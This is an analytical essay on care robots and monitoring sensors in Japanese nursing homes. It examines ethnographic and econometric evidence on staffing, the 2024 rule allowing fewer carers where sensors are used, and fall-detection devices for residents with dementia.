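Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, admires Wright's book and agrees with most of it. His main objection is that it describes in detail what the staff knew and felt but includes little about the residents' perspective. Most people in nursing homes are disabled, and disability activists have long demanded "nothing about us without us". He thinks the book describes Ito's behaviour and the staff's reactions to it without seriously considering other explanations.

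Hundt suggests an explanation. Noise and bright light can overwhelm people with dementia, as they can autistic people, and many autistic residents of nursing homes have never been diagnosed. Stroking something soft may help them calm down. Taking Paro to bed also gives someone who can't easily explain herself a reason to leave a crowded room. If Ito was using the seal this way, taking it away and pushing her to socialise would have removed a source of relief and added to the strain. Hundt doesn't claim to know that she was, and says his explanation might not apply to any particular resident in the book.

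Ito's behavior fits both his reading and the worried staff's. Her crying could have been distress or release. Her refusal to eat without Paro sounds alarming, but if she ate well with the seal beside her, the staff could have brought it to the table. It would help to know how much she talked to other people before Paro came, and whether she ate and slept better afterward. The "distaste and unease" that some staff felt isn't evidence that she was being harmed.

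Even if Hundt is right about the relief, the staff were right to worry about how heavily Ito had come to rely on Paro. The robot was only there on trial, and she was likely to suffer when it was taken away. A home that lends residents a companion for six weeks ought to decide beforehand what it will do for anyone who becomes attached to it.

Hundt mentions Paro's cost, the extra work for staff, the stigma and the risk of infection, and he doesn't conclude that homes should buy it. He wants researchers to compare robots with non-robotic solutions. For Ito, one such solution might have been a quieter place to sit.

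His objection seems to me to apply to Hug as well, although he doesn't raise it there. Some residents said the lift was fine, and Allison reports that the opposition to the robots came from the staff, while some residents didn't mind them or welcomed them. The staff's dislike of Hug decided the matter for everyone. In the later study of Hug, care workers showed residents the machine and asked whether they were willing to use it. In each home new to the machine, two of the three residents asked agreed. Letting at least some residents choose, as Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe recommend, is therefore quite practical.

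### When a robot makes the work better

When Sakura's staff turned Hug down, they were defending what makes their job worth doing. *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) describes work as meaningful when it lets people use skill and judgement, helps them develop virtues such as empathy, serves a worthwhile purpose, and fits with the rest of their lives, which includes getting recognition for it. A job can have some of these features without the others.

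A robot that takes over heavy or repetitive tasks may give a care worker more time to comfort people and leave her with more energy when she gets home. But if she spends the day supervising the robot and dealing with its faults, she has less of the contact with residents that care workers value most.

Voinea and Wangmo recommend that robots take over physically demanding tasks such as lifting. But Sakura's staff wanted to keep lifting residents themselves, even with bad backs. They were happy to give up vacuuming, seemingly because, unlike lifting, it doesn't involve a resident. Record-keeping fits the same pattern. When Vogt and König visited four other Japanese homes in 2019, they found staff reluctant to use robots, but judged that digital records could leave them more time for care.

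But care workers' sense of meaning shouldn't settle the question alone. Pride in lifting by hand could lead them to accept injury, much as the carers at Oakwood accepted low pay. Britain's safety regulator treats hoists as necessary equipment. In Japan, a 2014 survey found that only 14.7% of long-term care facilities had a floor or ceiling lift, and only a fifth of those facilities used it daily. An employer who never trains staff to use a lift benefits from their devotion while they suffer the back injuries.

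Staff may be able to protect their backs without losing contact with residents. The researchers who timed Hug had earlier studied a home that had used it for more than two years. They found that care workers' heart rates were lower when they used the machine and that they talked to residents more. Talking is easier for a care worker who isn't straining to hold someone up. If other homes get the same result, much of what Sakura's staff disliked about Hug could fade after the first few weeks.

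### Beyond Sakura

Besides studying Sakura, Wright interviewed managers and staff at several Japanese homes that had bought care robots, and heard that people had largely stopped using them within a few months. That makes it less likely that Sakura was simply a bad place to try them. But Taipei Times (2018) reported that the Shin-tomi nursing home in Tokyo was using 20 models that year, including Paro and Pepper. The government hoped other homes would follow Shin-tomi's example, and a showcase may put up with trouble that an ordinary home wouldn't, so its use of the robots is weak evidence that they saved any work.

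Wright was there before the robots came, so he could see jobs that a survey of managers would probably miss, such as explaining every day what Pepper was. But we can't tell from one home how common those jobs are, or how much of the work would remain after a year of practice. Wright told the podcast that he wouldn't give a blanket answer about care technology, and that software for predicting falls looked useful to him.

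The robots are also outdated, some more than others. Pepper dates from the 2010s, and many of its problems came from being quiet and unreliable. A present-day robot could talk with residents without a care worker repeating its words.

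## Robots and staffing across Japanese nursing homes

The Sakura home kept none of the robots it tried. A group of economists has studied hundreds of Japanese homes, many of which had bought robots. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, analysed a national survey that 857 nursing homes answered in 2017. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) ran their own surveys in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, which the journal *Labour Economics* published in 2025.

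Both studies found that homes with robots had more care workers and nurses, and less trouble keeping them. Economic theory allows for this, though it seems odd given that the government subsidises robots to make up for a shortage of staff. Robots reduce the need for people by taking over some tasks. They may also make the job bearable enough that fewer people quit, or make the home attractive enough to grow, and only data can show which effect is larger.

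### Which robots the homes had

In 2017, 26% of the homes had at least one care robot, up from 17.6% a year earlier. The survey used Japan's broad definition of a robot, which includes monitoring systems, typically bed pads or video devices that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. These were the most common kind, found in 14.9% of homes. Transfer robots were in 7.7%, either as suits that a care worker wears (4.7%) or as separate machines like Hug (3.3%). Mobility robots, which help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet, were in 5.3% of homes, and communication robots, which would include Pepper, were in 2.8%. Some homes had more than one kind.

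Few homes owned the kinds of robots Wright observed. More than half of the homes with any robot had a monitoring system, so the findings about "robots" in these studies are largely about sensors.

*Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites a report that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic equipment don't seem to use it effectively. Inadequate training may be part of the reason. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* describes a survey of 311 facilities, 63.1% of which lacked sufficient manuals for their care equipment. Only 2.7% had wearable transfer suits, while 52.1% had sliding boards, plain boards for moving someone from a bed to a chair.

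According to Eggleston and colleagues, the homes that bought robots were larger than the others, with 48 care workers on average against 40, and slightly more of their residents had severe needs. They were also more likely to have a personnel manager (68% against 58%) and to be trying to keep staff by improving wages (59% against 45%). If a home with robots has more staff, these differences may be the reason, rather than the robots.

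### Using subsidies as a natural experiment

Robots were not assigned to nursing homes by lottery, which would have been the cleanest way to measure their effect on staffing. The economists therefore looked for an instrumental variable, which here means something that had pushed some homes towards buying robots for reasons unrelated to their staffing.

The instrument is the number of robots per nursing home that each prefecture planned to subsidise in the year. From 2015, Japan's national government gave the 47 prefectures money to improve long-term care, and some used part of it to subsidise robots. They typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot, and homes applied on a first-come, first-served basis. In 2017 the plans ranged from none to slightly more than one robot per home, with an average of about one for every five homes.

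In the first of the calculation's two steps, the economists estimated how much the plans affected buying. They found that one more planned robot per home raised a home's chance of having a robot by 43 percentage points. A prefecture that planned one robot for every two homes should therefore have about 21 more homes with robots per hundred than a prefecture that planned none.

They then compared staffing. Their figures imply that homes in the first prefecture had about 6% more care workers, after adjustments for such things as residents' needs, other equipment, management and the local labour market. Now suppose that robots are the only reason for this difference. Then all of it comes from the 21 extra homes in each hundred, and the effect of a robot on one home must be:

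(difference in staffing) ÷ (difference in robot ownership) = 0.06 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.28

That is the study's headline figure, 28% more care workers.

This conclusion assumes that robots are the only reason staffing differed between prefectures with and without subsidies. Some evidence supports this. The subsidy was a little over a third of an average care worker's monthly wage, too little to pay for staff directly. The two groups of prefectures also had similar labour markets and populations, and the economists found no characteristic that clearly predicted which prefectures would offer a subsidy. But with only 47 prefectures and about twenty characteristics to test, they would have detected only large differences.

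A more worrying problem is that the planned numbers partly reflect what nursing homes already wanted. According to an appendix to the May 2026 version, municipalities began by asking homes whether they intended to adopt robots, and passed the answers up to the prefecture. A prefecture with many ambitious homes that are modernising and hiring at the same time will have a high planned number and a lot of staff, even if the robots have no effect on staffing. The same national fund also paid for recruiting care workers and improving buildings. The study adjusts for both, but has no direct measure of ambition.

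### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The economists also ran a simple regression, which compares homes with and without robots after the same adjustments but ignores the subsidies. The table shows both sets of results. Regular employees have contracts with no end date and usually work full time, while non-regular employees have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

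| Outcome in homes with robots | Simple regression | Using the subsidies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care workers | 4% more* | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All employees | 6% more* | 26% more |
| Regular care workers | 3% more* | 8% fewer* |
| Non-regular care workers | 8% more* | About twice as many |
| Manager reports a problem keeping staff | 2 points less likely* | 26 points less likely |

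In the simple regression, nursing homes with robots have 3 to 8% more staff, depending on the staff group. The increase estimated with the subsidy method is several times as large and is entirely among non-regular staff.

Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes turned to robots because they had trouble hiring. Their staff shortages would then hide some of the robots' benefit, making the simple regression estimate too low. This is plausible, but homes with robots also tended to have personnel managers and plans to raise wages, which should make the estimate too high. It isn't obvious which bias is stronger.

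The two methods also measure effects in different homes. The subsidy method measures the effect only in homes that bought a robot because of the subsidy, and those homes might gain more than average. But the average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about twelve more people, and it seems unlikely that a few bed sensors brought in that many. The estimate for non-regular care workers is even larger than the doubling reported in the paper. The regression uses logarithms, so a coefficient of 1.06 means nearly three times as many workers.

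The division in the formula is a more likely source of error. The formula attributes the entire 6% difference between prefectures to robots, and the division multiplies that difference by almost five. If ambitious management accounted for half of the difference, the true effect would be 14%. The study also records only whether a home has any robot, so if the subsidies led some homes to buy several, the method attributes their combined effect to owning one.

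This method can produce badly wrong estimates. In the appendix, the economists used the same instrument for transfer robots alone, and the coefficient implied about nineteen times as many non-regular care workers, which is far too large an effect for a lifting machine. The subsidies also led homes to buy monitoring systems, so the estimate for transfer robots included the effects of those systems.

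The 28% estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. Without any adjustments, the estimate for care workers is negative, though very imprecise, and it stays negative when the economists adjust for prefecture and basic facts about the home. It rises to 28% only when they adjust for the number of residents at each level of need. That adjustment is sensible, because a home with more residents needs more staff, but a solid result would normally change less. The increase in non-regular care workers is more consistent, appearing as soon as the economists adjust for prefecture and remaining after every later adjustment.

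Stanford HAI's *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2020), the abstract of a talk by Eggleston and Lee, describes an early version of the study. It also used 2017 data and the subsidies, but reported that robots had "little causal impact on overall staffing or wages". By January 2021 the estimate was 28%. Researchers often revise their models for good reasons, but an estimate that appeared only after a revision is less certain.

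The effect on the number of staff is probably closer to the few per cent estimated by the simple regression. There is better evidence that more staff were on temporary and part-time contracts. The paper describes its evidence of causation as only suggestive and calls for more research. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* goes further, saying that the researchers compared staffing trends and "could confidently isolate" the causal effect, but they had only one year of data. They tried to repeat the analysis for 2018 and couldn't, because so many prefectures offered subsidies by then that there was too little difference between them.

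The study also bears on Wright's suspicion that robots make it easier to replace skilled carers with migrants. Homes with robots were more likely than those without to employ foreign workers (21% against 14%) and to plan to hire them (41% against 30%). The economists used the subsidies to test whether robots were the cause and found no sign that they were. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but the simplest explanation is that homes short of staff try both robots and foreign workers.

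### Surveying homes twice

For the second study, the economists surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. This gave them panel data, so they could track changes in individual homes over time. The national survey did not allow this because it drew a new sample each year. They asked about staffing, quality of care, management and the number and type of robots. In 2022 they also asked to what extent robots carried out particular tasks.

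The effects on staffing were much smaller than 28%. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists report that a home with 10% more robots had about 0.24% more employees. The link was strongest for monitoring systems. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people. These are associations, and a growing home may buy sensors and hire people at the same time. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots did have more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. The 2017 study, by contrast, found no effect on revenue growth, perhaps because Japanese homes were already nearly full.

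Residents seemed to do better in homes with more robots, especially those with more monitoring systems. Staff restrained people less often, and fewer residents had pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies too long in one position. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours technology, reports a 26% reduction in pressure ulcers and a 7% reduction in falls at night.

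Sensors could plausibly help with both. Some monitoring pads record how much a person moves, which could show staff who needs turning. Staff who get an alert when a resident stands up also have less reason to tie him to a chair. But the survey can't fully separate the effect of sensors from that of good management, because a well-run home might buy sensors and also turn its residents more often. The homes that answered were also not a nationally representative sample.

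Mobility robots were associated with more falls. The economists suggest that problems arise when frail people use new machines to move about more. The falls could be a reason to supervise the robots' use closely, but they don't show whether residents are worse off. A resident who never leaves a chair won't fall while walking but will lose the strength to walk. To judge a mobility robot fairly, we'd need to know how many people fell, how badly they were hurt, and how much more they walked.

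As homes adopted each type of robot, robots did a larger share of the matching tasks, and Lee and colleagues conclude that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks that support good care. But their evidence is the share of each task that homes attributed to robots, which doesn't measure how much time workers spent on it. If a care worker takes longer to lift someone with a machine than by hand, the robot's share of lifting rises and so does the time she spends on it. One of the three groups of tasks in which robots took a larger share was also communication, which many people would count as human touch.

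### Whether carers gained time

To know whether robots free up carers, one would want to know how many hours of care each resident received and what carers did in those hours. The 2017 survey counted workers but didn't record hours, so replacing one full-time worker with two part-timers appears as an increase in staff. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that robots may have no effect on staffing once hours are taken into account, and that they can't tell whether residents got more care or less.

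Labour may have grown less than the number of staff. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, used the same subsidies and found that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly wages by about 22% and the share of a home's revenue that went to wages by 7.7 percentage points. A home could employ more people and still spend a smaller share of its revenue on wages if many of those people worked short hours or earned less. The May 2026 version leaves wages out of its main results, though an appendix still includes the lower pay for nurses.

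The 2021 paper offers a benign explanation. Regular nurses check on residents at night, and if monitoring systems replace some of those rounds, nurses may earn less because they work fewer night shifts. More of them may also have chosen to work part time. Many nurses would be glad to give up night shifts, but perhaps not if it meant losing a fifth of their pay, and the economists say they can't tell whether the lighter work made up for the loss. The estimated fall in wages comes from the same method as the 28% increase in staff, so it may be just as inflated. The simple regression showed no clear difference in nurses' pay.

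Around a third of managers said that keeping staff was a problem, and by the subsidy method, robots made them 26 percentage points less likely to say so, which would remove most of the problem. But the homes also reported how many care workers had left and joined, and the effect of robots on those numbers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2020 abstract reported that robots increased turnover among regular care workers, a result absent from the 2026 version. The panel study found that fewer employees left as homes added robots, so robots likely improve retention somewhat, but probably by much less than 26 points.

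Most of the evidence that robots lighten the work comes from managers. In January 2020 the economists asked more than 700 of them whether they agreed with statements about robots, and large majorities did:

| Statement | Managers who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Wearable transfer robots reduce workers' physical burden | 85.7% |
| Non-wearable transfer robots reduce workers' physical burden | 87.6% |
| Monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress | 72.1% |
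| Monitoring robots help workers understand and monitor residents' behaviour | 77.1% |

Only 3.3% of homes had a non-wearable transfer robot in 2017, so most of these managers' homes had probably never had one. Workers who had used monitoring robots were less enthusiastic. In a Japanese government survey, 42% of them said the robots reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often. The two surveys asked about much the same subject in different words, but the thirty-point gap suggests that managers' answers are a poor substitute for asking carers.

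More part-time work isn't necessarily bad for carers. According to the 2021 paper, over 60% of non-regular nurses and care workers in long-stay homes didn't want to become regular employees, and the Japan Nursing Association encourages part-time contracts to reduce stress. A short shift in a home with sensors may be the only care job that someone with children or a bad back can do, but it is a worse job for someone who needs a full wage and a pension. More part-timers can also mean more unfamiliar faces for residents, though a home that loses fewer staff offers more continuity.

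### More staff and more work

Wright found that robots added to the carers' work, while the economists found more staff and fewer complaints about retention. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different machines. A bed sensor stays under the mattress, so it needs little of the fetching, explaining and supervising that took up time at Sakura, though false alarms can also create work.

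The studies also have different limitations. The economists counted employees, pressure ulcers and falls, so they would have missed the extra minutes of work that Wright saw. His trials were too short to show whether fewer staff quit. The homes differed too: Sakura's manager rejected the robots, whereas most of the homes with robots in the economists' data had chosen to buy them.

If robots need people to move, clean and supervise them, a home that buys them may have to hire more staff to do the extra work. The economists prefer the explanation that robots make the job easier and so help homes to recruit. An increase in staff is consistent with both explanations, and the fall in reported retention problems is only modest evidence for theirs.

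*Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a scoping review of 69 studies, found that researchers often cite the shortage of carers as their reason for studying robots, but few examined how the robots affected carers' work. In 27 of the studies, researchers, nursing staff or relatives had to help residents use the robot. Two studies found that operating robots increased staff workload. It is also unclear whether staff help is worth the time, since three studies got better results when staff took part and two when staff did less.

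A 2024 review by Trainum and colleagues, which Eggleston and colleagues cite, found that nursing staff agreed robots should act as assistants and reduce their workload, but that robots had not yet realised this potential. Staff were more willing to give robots heavy or indirect tasks than bathing, feeding, companionship or emotional support. A 2021 review by Persson, Redmalm and Iversen found that robots reduced some work, as with feeding devices that let patients eat with less help, but created new work, including repairs and helping residents deal with the robot.

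A Japanese government pilot in 40 nursing homes shows that robots can help care workers without saving them time. Staff who used non-wearable transfer machines said that the machines took time to use but improved communication and safety. Managers said that with monitoring systems one care worker could sometimes give help that had previously required several, although the time required did not fall. A care worker benefits if she no longer has to find a colleague before helping someone, or is less afraid of missing a fall at night, but neither change means that she can look after more residents.

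In 2017 most homes had far more staff than the legal minimum of one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so robots had little to do with meeting it. Since 2024 Japan has let some homes that use sensors operate with fewer carers. This policy depends on sensors saving hours of work, which the 2017 survey did not measure.

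## Japan's rule allowing fewer carers where sensors are used

Fee-paying care homes licensed under Japan's public long-term care insurance normally need one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care. Since April 2024, a home that uses several technologies and reorganises its work may employ 0.9 full-time equivalents for every three instead.

For a home with 60 residents, the usual minimum is 60 ÷ 3 = 20 posts, and the exception lowers it to 20 × 0.9 = 18. At 40 hours a week, losing two posts removes 80 hours of staff time, or 4,800 minutes. Divided among 60 residents over seven days, that is about 11 of the 114 minutes of staff time per resident per day. Staff also spend some of those 114 minutes on paperwork, cleaning and walking between rooms, so residents need not lose any care if the technology saves 11 minutes of that other work.

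### From a company's proposal to a rule

SOMPO Care, a company that runs such homes, proposed the change to the government's regulatory reform council in December 2021, and in June 2022 the cabinet promised to test the idea and decide by March 2024 (Cabinet Office, *Status of the Review of Flexible Staffing Standards in Facilities for Older People*, 2023).

Japan already had a similar rule for night shifts. The health ministry's *Proposed Revisions to the Council's Report* (2023) describes a 2021 rule for special nursing homes, which take people with greater needs. If every bed has a sensor and all night staff use headsets or similar devices, a home with 26 to 60 residents may have the equivalent of 1.6 night workers instead of two. At least one worker must always be on duty, and may be alone for part of the night.

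SOMPO Care's trial introduced other changes besides sensors. New bathing equipment let one worker give baths that had required two. A device turned residents whom staff had been turning every two hours, and messages on work devices replaced the daily handover. Some of the carers' work went to other people rather than machines. A separate group of helpers laid tables, made beds and cleaned rooms. The helpers' sample timetable also includes asking residents about their wishes for future care, which is a delicate conversation to give to a helper.

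The government ran trials in 12 homes in the 2022 financial year and five in 2023. One round lasted about five months and the other about two. Six of the 17 homes ended with more than three residents per worker, and the highest ratio was 3.30. The ministry cited that maximum when it chose a minimum of 0.9 workers per three residents. This allows 3.33 residents per worker, slightly more than any home reached in the trials.

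Another round in 2024 measured how staff spent their time. The table combines the Cabinet Office's figures with those in the health ministry's *On the Exceptional Relaxation of Staffing Standards* (2025). The 2024 ratios for groups of homes are simple averages, and the last column is estimated from the two columns before it.

| Trial | Residents per worker | Direct care in an eight-hour shift | Direct care per resident |
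| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, 12 homes | 2.49 to 2.88 | – | – |
| 2023, 5 homes | 2.73 to 2.86 | – | – |
| 2024, 3 homes continuing from 2023 | 2.80 to 2.98 | 209 to 232 minutes | Up 4% |
| 2024, 6 new homes | 2.66 to 2.91 | 234 to 251 minutes | Down 2% |
| 2024, 1 special nursing home | 2.7 to 3.0 | 258 to 277 minutes | Down 3% |

The ministry reports that direct care increased. Workers did give more direct care per shift, but each also had more residents to look after. In the six new homes, the average resident got slightly less direct care than before. The 4% rise in the continuing homes may be an overestimate, because the ministry compared working time with the previous year but staffing only with the previous summer.

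The homes ran with fewer staff, and direct care per resident hardly changed, which is a better result than critics of the rule might expect. But this doesn't show that a full 10% cut in staff would be harmless. If each carer gave 234 minutes of direct care per shift before such a cut, each remaining carer would have to give 260, or 26 more, to keep care per resident the same. The new homes gained 17 minutes.

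Some of the extra care time came from "slack time", which the ministry defines as working time in which staff are free to respond to something sudden. In the continuing homes, direct care rose by 23 minutes per shift, while slack time fell from 37 minutes to 23. Some of that slack may have been wasted, but some of it allowed carers to come at once when a resident fell. Turning it into scheduled care intensifies carers' work, even if residents benefit on an ordinary day.

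Staff didn't report more stress. In the new homes, the share of staff with weak stress reactions on an 18-item questionnaire rose from 49% to 56%. Night workers made fewer rounds between floors and used the time for records and rotas. In the continuing homes, staff saw residents' facial expressions increase in 61% of ratings, up from 16%, but the staff knew their own methods were being tested.

### What a home must do first

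The health ministry's notice *Points to Note on Staffing Standards for Specified Facilities* (2024) sets out the conditions. Hiroshima Prefecture's *Promoting the Use of Care Robots, ICT and Other Technologies* adds the requirement about room visits. Before a home may go below the normal minimum, it must:

- install a sensor in every room that alerts staff when a resident leaves the bed, give everyone on shift a headset or chat tool, and keep care records digitally (residents or their families have to agree to the sensors);
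- redistribute tasks, for example by giving meals and cleaning to helpers or outside firms;
- set up a committee that includes the staff who give the care as well as managers;
- try the new arrangements for at least three months at normal staffing;
- make sure that staff get their rest breaks, and look for times of day when they are overloaded;
- name emergency staff who can arrive within about 30 minutes;
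- check the equipment routinely, and periodically with the manufacturer;
- train staff to use it and to learn from accidents and near misses;
- keep visiting the rooms of residents who need it.

During the trial, the home rosters its usual number of staff, but some of them wait in the building without working while the rest provide the care. If the smaller team can't cope, the waiting staff can step in. This protects residents, but it probably also makes the work less stressful than it will be once the spare staff have gone.

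The home then compares the periods before and after. Direct care must take up a larger share of staff time, and average working hours and overtime must both fall. Residents' wellbeing and daily functioning must not get worse, and staff stress must not increase. An earlier draft, of 11 December 2023, ruled out only "marked" deterioration in the scores of residents and staff. The version from a week later omits that word, so any decline now counts.

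A home that passes the trial may reduce staffing only to the level it tested. If it managed with 3.2 residents per worker, it needs a new trial before it can assign more residents to each worker. The committee must keep meeting at least every three months, and the home must repeat the measurements every year.

These conditions are demanding, but the measurements have gaps. The test measures the share of staff time spent on direct care, so a home can pass even if each resident gets fewer minutes of it. The comparison also covers only people surveyed both before and after, so it leaves out workers who quit during the trial and residents who went into hospital and didn't come back. The committee reviews accidents and near misses caused by the equipment, but falls and pressure ulcers aren't counted in deciding whether a home passes.

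### Fewer staff and more pressure ulcers

Carers prevent pressure ulcers partly by turning people, which takes time. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* used surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Homes with more full-time-equivalent care staff per resident reported fewer ulcers, after adjustment for the severity of residents' needs and the home's characteristics. The link held for care workers and nurses separately, and after further adjustment for staff turnover. Staffing was not significantly linked to the use of restraints.

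The size of the effect is hard to apply to the rule because the unit is unclear. The study reports 2.74 fewer ulcers for one more full-time worker, but it measures staffing per resident. If the figure means one more worker in the whole home, cutting two posts would add more than five ulcers among 60 residents, which is hard to believe. If it means one more worker for every resident, the same cut would add about a tenth of an ulcer. The study is therefore more useful for showing that homes with fewer staff tend to have more ulcers than for estimating how many more, and it shows only a correlation.

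The earlier panel study also linked monitoring systems to fewer ulcers. A home using the exception would add sensors and have fewer carers, and neither study estimates the net effect of doing both. The simplest remedy would be to require homes to count ulcers and falls during the trial and every year afterwards.

### The argument over the rule

The main argument for the exception is that there may not be enough carers to hire. According to the Digital Agency's *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings*, Japan will need about 570,000 more care workers by 2040. If a home can't fill its posts, requiring more than 18 well-equipped carers may force it to close a corridor or refuse admissions.

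Some special nursing homes already turn people away. At the care-fee council's 260th meeting (minutes, 2026), a council member from an association of people with dementia and their families described calls from relatives whom homes had put off. The homes said that caring for someone with severe symptoms might exhaust staff and make them quit. Technology may help homes cope with losing staff. The special nursing home in the 2024 trial lost staff to resignations and sick leave, and its employees credited the devices with keeping care at the same level.

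At the same meeting, the representative of Rengo, Japan's trade union confederation, supported the technology but urged caution about using it to lower staffing. He argued that the time saved should go to residents, because a device can't replace talking to them, observing them and dealing with their families. Chatbots can now do some of the talking, but the rule requires only bed sensors, headsets or chat tools for staff, and digital records, none of which can talk to residents. Rengo also wants the government to keep checking staff turnover, rest breaks and the quality of care wherever it relaxes the standard.

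Expert witnesses raised a similar worry in the upper house of parliament in June 2026. Several warned that looser standards would add to the burden on care workers, according to *Fair Care Insurance* (2026) in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

The national association of special nursing homes asked the council to relax the rule further and to help with running costs as well as purchases. Its members are under more financial pressure than the fee-paying homes, which gives them a stronger reason to cut staff. In the association's own survey, 49.5% made a loss in the 2024 financial year, whereas fee-paying homes had an average margin of 5.3% in a government survey. Residents of special nursing homes also need more care, at an average of 3.92 on Japan's five-level scale compared with 2.70 in fee-paying homes, so cutting staff in special nursing homes carries more risk.

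### Nine homes

By the end of November 2025, three operators were using the exception in nine homes. *Daily Life Care for Residents of Specified Facilities* (2026), a ministry paper, counts about 6,400 homes of the eligible kinds, so roughly one in 700 was using it.

The most likely reason is that most homes had no use for the rule. In 2023 the average fee-paying home had 2.6 residents per worker, or about 23 posts for 60 residents, while the law requires 20. Such a home could cut three posts without installing sensors, setting up a committee or running a trial. It presumably keeps them because it needs them, or because families choose homes partly by their staffing.

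Lack of equipment can't fully explain why so few homes use the exception. The 2024 reform also introduced two monthly productivity payments, which homes can claim without cutting staff. The lower payment is 10 units per resident, at roughly 10 yen a unit. To claim it, a home must use at least one of the technologies and report on residents' wellbeing, working hours and paid leave. The higher payment is 100 units per resident and requires all three technologies, a redistribution of tasks, data on staff stress and use of time, and evidence that the changes worked. In October 2025, 30.6% of the larger category of fee-paying homes claimed the lower payment and 8.5% the higher. The homes claiming the higher payment, more than 500 in all, had met conditions close to those of the exception, but almost all of them kept to the ordinary staffing minimum.

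The payments are small. A home with 60 residents gets about 60,000 yen a month at the higher rate, and one council member said running the equipment often costs more. A provider body has asked for a rate between the higher and lower ones, according to Fukushi Shimbun's *Calls for Higher Basic Fees* (2026). Under the ministry's *On the 2026 Revision of Care Fees* (2026), care staff can now also get an extra 7,000 yen a month themselves if their employers work on productivity or cooperate with other providers.

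The finance ministry's advisory council has a different explanation for why technology has changed so little. Fukushi Shimbun's *Fiscal Council Calls for Care Fees to Reflect Actual Conditions* (2026) reports its recommendations of 20 November. Surveys so far have found no statistically significant link between care technology and either productivity or wages. The council thinks this is partly because homes that cut staff can lose bonuses tied to staffing levels, so it wants to reduce those bonuses and ease the conditions attached to them. But the surveys would also find no link if the technology saved little labour. Cutting the bonuses before the cause is known would push homes to reduce staff even if their sensors had freed no time.

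### The 2027 revision

The next regular revision of care fees takes effect in April 2027, and by early December 2026 the government had not announced an extension of the exception. The ministry's July list of issues for fee-paying homes doesn't mention it. The 2023 agreement allowed an extension to other kinds of home before the revision if trials succeeded in several homes run by several operators. The 2024 round included only one special nursing home.

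The government is nevertheless moving towards allowing fewer staff. Care News Joint's *Dementia Group Homes: One Night Worker for Two Units* reports a ministry proposal for the 2027 revision that would let one person cover two units of a dementia group home at night if certain conditions, including safety measures, are met. The normal minimum is one person per unit. Some members of the care-fee council objected.

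A government plan from June 2025 also aims to change staffing ratios across the main types of home by 8.1% from their 2023 level by 2029, and by 33.2% by 2040. If the 2040 target means a third more residents per worker, the average fee-paying home would go from 2.6 residents per worker to about 3.5, which is more than even the exception now permits.

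## Sensors and cameras in the bedrooms of people with dementia

Japan's staffing exception depends on sensors in residents' bedrooms. Many of those residents have dementia. They may benefit most from a sensor, but they are also the least able to say whether they want someone to watch them in bed. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, Nickels and colleagues, 2021) reports that nursing home residents with dementia fall an average of 4.1 times a year, compared with 2.3 for other residents, and that people with dementia are the least likely to call for help after a fall.

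Lying on the floor after a fall is dangerous in itself. Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, cite a British review in which about a fifth of older people who fell lay there for more than an hour. Lying there that long can cause dehydration, pressure ulcers and muscle breakdown that is sometimes fatal.

### How the devices work

The simplest device is a pressure mat beside the bed, which sends a signal when someone puts about 10 kg on it. It does not detect a resident who gets out on the other side, and residents can also trip over it.

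A sensor under the mattress measures pressure and small movements. Software uses these to work out whether the person is in bed, how fast her heart is beating and how well she is sleeping, and staff see the results on a screen. Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025), in *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, studied one such device in three Canadian homes. It gave wrong readings for a resident who was very light and for two residents who shared a bed.

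A radar sensor on the ceiling sends out radio waves and picks up the reflections, and a neural network distinguishes someone getting out of bed from someone turning over. The system that Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues (2026) tested in *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* then sends a warning without a picture to the nurses' phones.

A depth camera shines near-infrared light into the room and uses the reflected light to measure how far away things are, so it also works in the dark. In the system Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, software marks 18 points on the body, joins them into a stick figure and follows it from frame to frame. Staff get an alert if the figure's posture changes in a way that suggests a fall.

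The Nobi lamp, which Capstick and colleagues evaluated, is a ceiling light with a camera and AI inside. According to Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*, it asks a person who has fallen whether they are all right. If they call for help or don't answer, it sends staff a message. Residents choose whether staff also see a full image, a stick figure or no image.

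Radar spares residents from being seen undressed, and Eichenbrenner and colleagues even say that their radar system processes no personal data. But nurses need a warning to tell them which bed it came from, and a log of when the resident in that bed gets up at night is personal data. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* points out that anyone looking at images from thermal cameras can recognise people and what they are doing.

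### Missed falls and false alarms

A fall detector's sensitivity is the share of real falls that set off an alert, and its positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were real falls. Software that classifies more movements as falls will usually miss fewer real falls but raise more false alarms.

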